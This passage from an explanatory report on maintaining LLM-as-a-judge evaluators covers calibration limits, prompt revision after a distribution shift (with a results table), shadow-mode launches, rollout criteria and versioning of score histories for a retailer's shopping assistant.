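But temperature scaling can't fix the retailer's verdicts. It never moves a score across 0.5, so the same heat-pump answers would pass. Platt scaling can change verdicts, but it can make them worse. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it on other domains and accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and their measure of decision cost rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

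The audit had only 40 questions per domain and tested each conversion on 24 of them, so some of the apparent harm is due to chance. The 1,176 transfers also reuse the same questions many times, so they provide less evidence than 1,176 independent tests would. All the questions were in English, and fixed rules or a small model determined which answers were correct. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the retailer, but other work gives some support for collecting local labels. In preliminary tests, *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) found that borrowed calibrations beat the raw judge but did much worse than calibrations trained on the target benchmark.

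### Rewriting the judge's prompt

If a judge ranks answers badly, a better rubric may help, because it can change the order of the scores. The revision needs human labels to guide it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubric clarification on a panel of five judges without human labels. The judges agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase.

Kleinkop and colleagues tested whether repeated, labelled revisions can keep a judge accurate when the cases change. Their system, PromptOps, determines when to revise the prompt, which labelled cases to use and which revision method to apply. They ran it with two judges, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, on streams of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. The reference score was the average of three human ratings from 1 to 5. Scheduled updates followed turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, but the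 distribution of reference scores changed abruptly after turn 214. The judges therefore scored 51 turns after the change with prompts tuned before it.

The table shows the median error in points on the Low-First streams, with the improvement over the original prompt in brackets. The "Rubric" method rewrites only the scoring rubric, and TPE selects labelled examples to include in the prompt. GEPA revises the prompt by generating and selecting variants, while SIMBA adds rules or examples. An arrow means that one method followed another, and S, M and L are small, medium and large settings.

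| Judge and method | Before the shift (turns 164–214) | Just after (215–265) | End (418–500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Rubric (S) | 0.38 (54%) | 0.67 (−8%) | 0.48 (32%) |
| GPT, Rubric (M) | 0.37 (58%) | 0.66 (−12%) | 0.52 (25%) |
| GPT, TPE (S) | 0.73 (11%) | 0.59 (5%) | 0.65 (11%) |
| GPT, GEPA (S) | 0.39 (53%) | 0.61 (1%) | 0.61 (16%) |
| GPT, GEPA (S) → TPE (S) | 0.41 (51%) | 0.49 (21%) | 0.51 (27%) |
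| GPT, SIMBA (S) → Rubric (M) | 0.37 (58%) | 0.61 (7%) | 0.46 (34%) |
| Gemma, Rubric (S) | 0.44 (52%) | 0.83 (1%) | 0.62 (36%) |
| Gemma, Rubric (L) | 0.34 (59%) | 1.04 (−11%) | 0.59 (39%) |
| Gemma, TPE (L) | 0.56 (40%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.54 (32%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (S) | 0.40 (57%) | 0.54 (43%) | 0.51 (43%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (M) | 0.35 (59%) | 0.58 (31%) | 0.47 (51%) |
| Gemma, SIMBA (S) → Rubric (M) | 0.45 (51%) | 0.72 (23%) | 0.58 (39%) |

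Just after the shift, three of the twelve tuned set-ups did worse than the untouched prompt, and all three used rubric rewriting. By the end, all twelve outperformed it, though most had not regained their full earlier lead.

A tuned prompt can fall behind when the mix of scores changes, because tuning fits it to how common each score was as well as to how to recognise each one. Suppose 80% of the unclear cases deserve a 2 and 20% deserve a 5. A prompt that leads the judge to give all these cases a 2 has an average error of 0.6, while one that leads it to give them a 4 has an error of 1.8. If the proportions reverse, the first prompt's error rises to 2.4 and the second's falls to 1.2. Something similar may have happened here, since the GPT judge's percentages imply that the untouched prompt's error fell from roughly 0.83 to 0.62 at the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues consider the results consistent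 with over-specialisation but don't claim to have proved it.

The problem was worse on the streams called Split. The error of GPT with Rubric (M) rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the shift. It rose again to 1.33 after the next scheduled update, about twice the untouched prompt's error, before ending at 0.44. The default rule for choosing test cases may explain the delayed recovery. Each update compared candidate prompts on the previous update's training cases. At turn 265, these cases came from turns 96 to 163, all before the shift, so the test favoured prompts that suited the old cases. On the third type of stream, called Easy, every tuned set-up still had a lower error than the untouched prompt after the shift.

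Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating the prompt whenever the average error over recent turns reached a limit, but only with the GPT judge on the Low-First streams. With a window of 20 turns and a limit of 0.4, the overall error for Rubric (M) was 0.47, compared with 0.53 under scheduled updates. The error for GEPA was 0.49, but the size of that gain is unclear because the paper gives the scheduled result as 0.59 in one table and 0.55 in another. With a window of 50 turns and a limit of 0.6, the error for Rubric (M) was 0.56, worse than with scheduled updates.

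The more sensitive trigger may have helped mainly by updating more often. Most errors in the table are above 0.4, so a limit of 0.4 would be reached repeatedly even without a new shift.

These experiments also gave the system a human score immediately after every turn and treated that score as correct. The retailer's raters might label one answer in 50 and take two weeks to return each label. Filling a window of 20 labels would then take 1,000 answers, a week's worth, and the last label would arrive two weeks later. A short window is also noisy. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge with a true average error of 0.35 will exceed a limit of 0.4 in about a third of 20-label windows. Mistaken labels would add false alarms and could write the raters' mistakes into the prompt. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a human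 review gate at Netflix that offers some protection against a bad automatic revision.

### Launching on a new surface

If the retailer wants to use its evaluator on answers sent by text message, it can first run the evaluator *in shadow*, recording its verdicts without acting on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests a similar "silent mode" after tests on archived cases and before clinical use.

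*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes such a launch in detail. Wu built an observer that checks an AI agent's output for errors that look like plausible content. On its first shadow run, the observer wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as meaningless filler, an error that would have recurred daily. Wu fixed it, and the observer then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. Before reading the shadow data, Wu had set three conditions for going live: no unfixed recurring false alarm, either a confirmed detection or a clean record, and almost no cost on quiet days.

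The program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the switch's setting, so the observer would have stayed in shadow indefinitely. Wu found this before the launch, but on the first live day another fault kept the observer's verdicts from affecting the scores, although they were reported as doing so. The retailer should therefore send a known bad answer through the live system to check that the evaluator stops it, and test the switch back to shadow. Wu's observer flagged nothing in 12 recorded live days, so Wu reports its precision as undefined instead of 100%.

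During the shadow run, people should label a random sample of text-message answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The retailer can use half the labels to choose a threshold or revise the prompt, and keep the other half for a final test. If it tries ten prompts, each correct 85% of the time, and measures each on 100 answers with independent measurement errors, the best result will average about 90% by luck. The held-back half gives a fair estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy. But if the team keeps revising the prompt after looking at that half, those labels become tuning data and the next test needs new ones.

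The team should set its limits for each slice before it sees the final results. A false-pass rate that is acceptable for delivery questions may be too high for electrical safety. Naik and colleagues require a replacement judge to do no worse than the old one on high-risk slices. To check this, the team needs enough labels to compare the two judges on each of those slices. If exactly one of the judges is right on 10% of answers, 100 labels give a 95% margin of about 6 percentage points on the difference in accuracy, and a margin of 3 points takes about 430 labels. If a slice is too small for that, people can continue to make the decisions there.

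The evaluator can then start to act on a small share of the traffic. For prompt changes in general, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate rollback if pass rates or user satisfaction fall. This is less suitable for an evaluator. With 1,000 text messages a week, 10% of the traffic for two days is about 29 answers. The pass rate may also fall because a stricter evaluator is working correctly. The retailer should therefore label a random sample of live verdicts and expand the evaluator's share of traffic only when it has enough labels.

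*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the criteria for stopping a limited rollout before it begins. The running bet on disagreements would suit this purpose because the team can check it after every label. If it raises an alarm, the retailer can return the evaluator to shadow mode and have people make the decisions again.

### Marking breaks in the score history

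A successful repair to the evaluator can make the assistant look worse. If the heat-pump scale has shifted and the retailer raises the threshold to 0.7, the pass rate for heat-pump answers falls from 80% to 55%, and the overall pass rate falls from 80% to 75%. Yet the assistant is as good as before, and the number of bad answers that pass has fallen from 97 to 57 per thousand.

The retailer should store the versions of the judge, prompt, rubric, threshold, calibration and policy with every score so that it can explain such jumps later. A change to any of these should start a new line on the chart, with a note. Wu used recorded fields to decide whether each day belonged to the shadow or live period, even where a report's label disagreed. The analysis left out the day of the switch because the mode was only recorded from partway through that day. It also left a gap for a day when the computer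 was off. Wu had a separate rule for excluding false records, because the observer's own tests had been adding invented failures to the real history for about two months.

Adding a constant to a new judge's results to join them to the old judge's trend line is risky, because the gap between the judges can change with the share of good answers. Suppose the old judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, while the new judge passes 90% and 2.5%. When 80% of answers are good, the old judge passes 80% of all answers and the new one passes 72.5%, so the retailer adds 7.5 points to all the new results. If the share of good answers later falls to 60%, the new judge will pass 55%, which the retailer will adjust to 62.5%, but the old judge would have passed 65%.

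Rescoring old answers with the new judge gives a better comparison. At the price per call in Li's drift experiments, rescoring 500 stored answers from each of the past 12 months would cost about $9, and each monthly pass rate would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The retailer should also keep the original scores, since they show which answers the old judge passed.

When the standard itself has changed, the assistant's past performance should still be judged by the old rule. An answer that stated a 30-day returns window was correct before the retailer cut the window to 14 days, so rescoring it under the new rule would make the assistant's past work look worse than it was. Rescoring is still useful for finding how many old answers would now be wrong, which matters if the retailer plans to reuse them as training examples.
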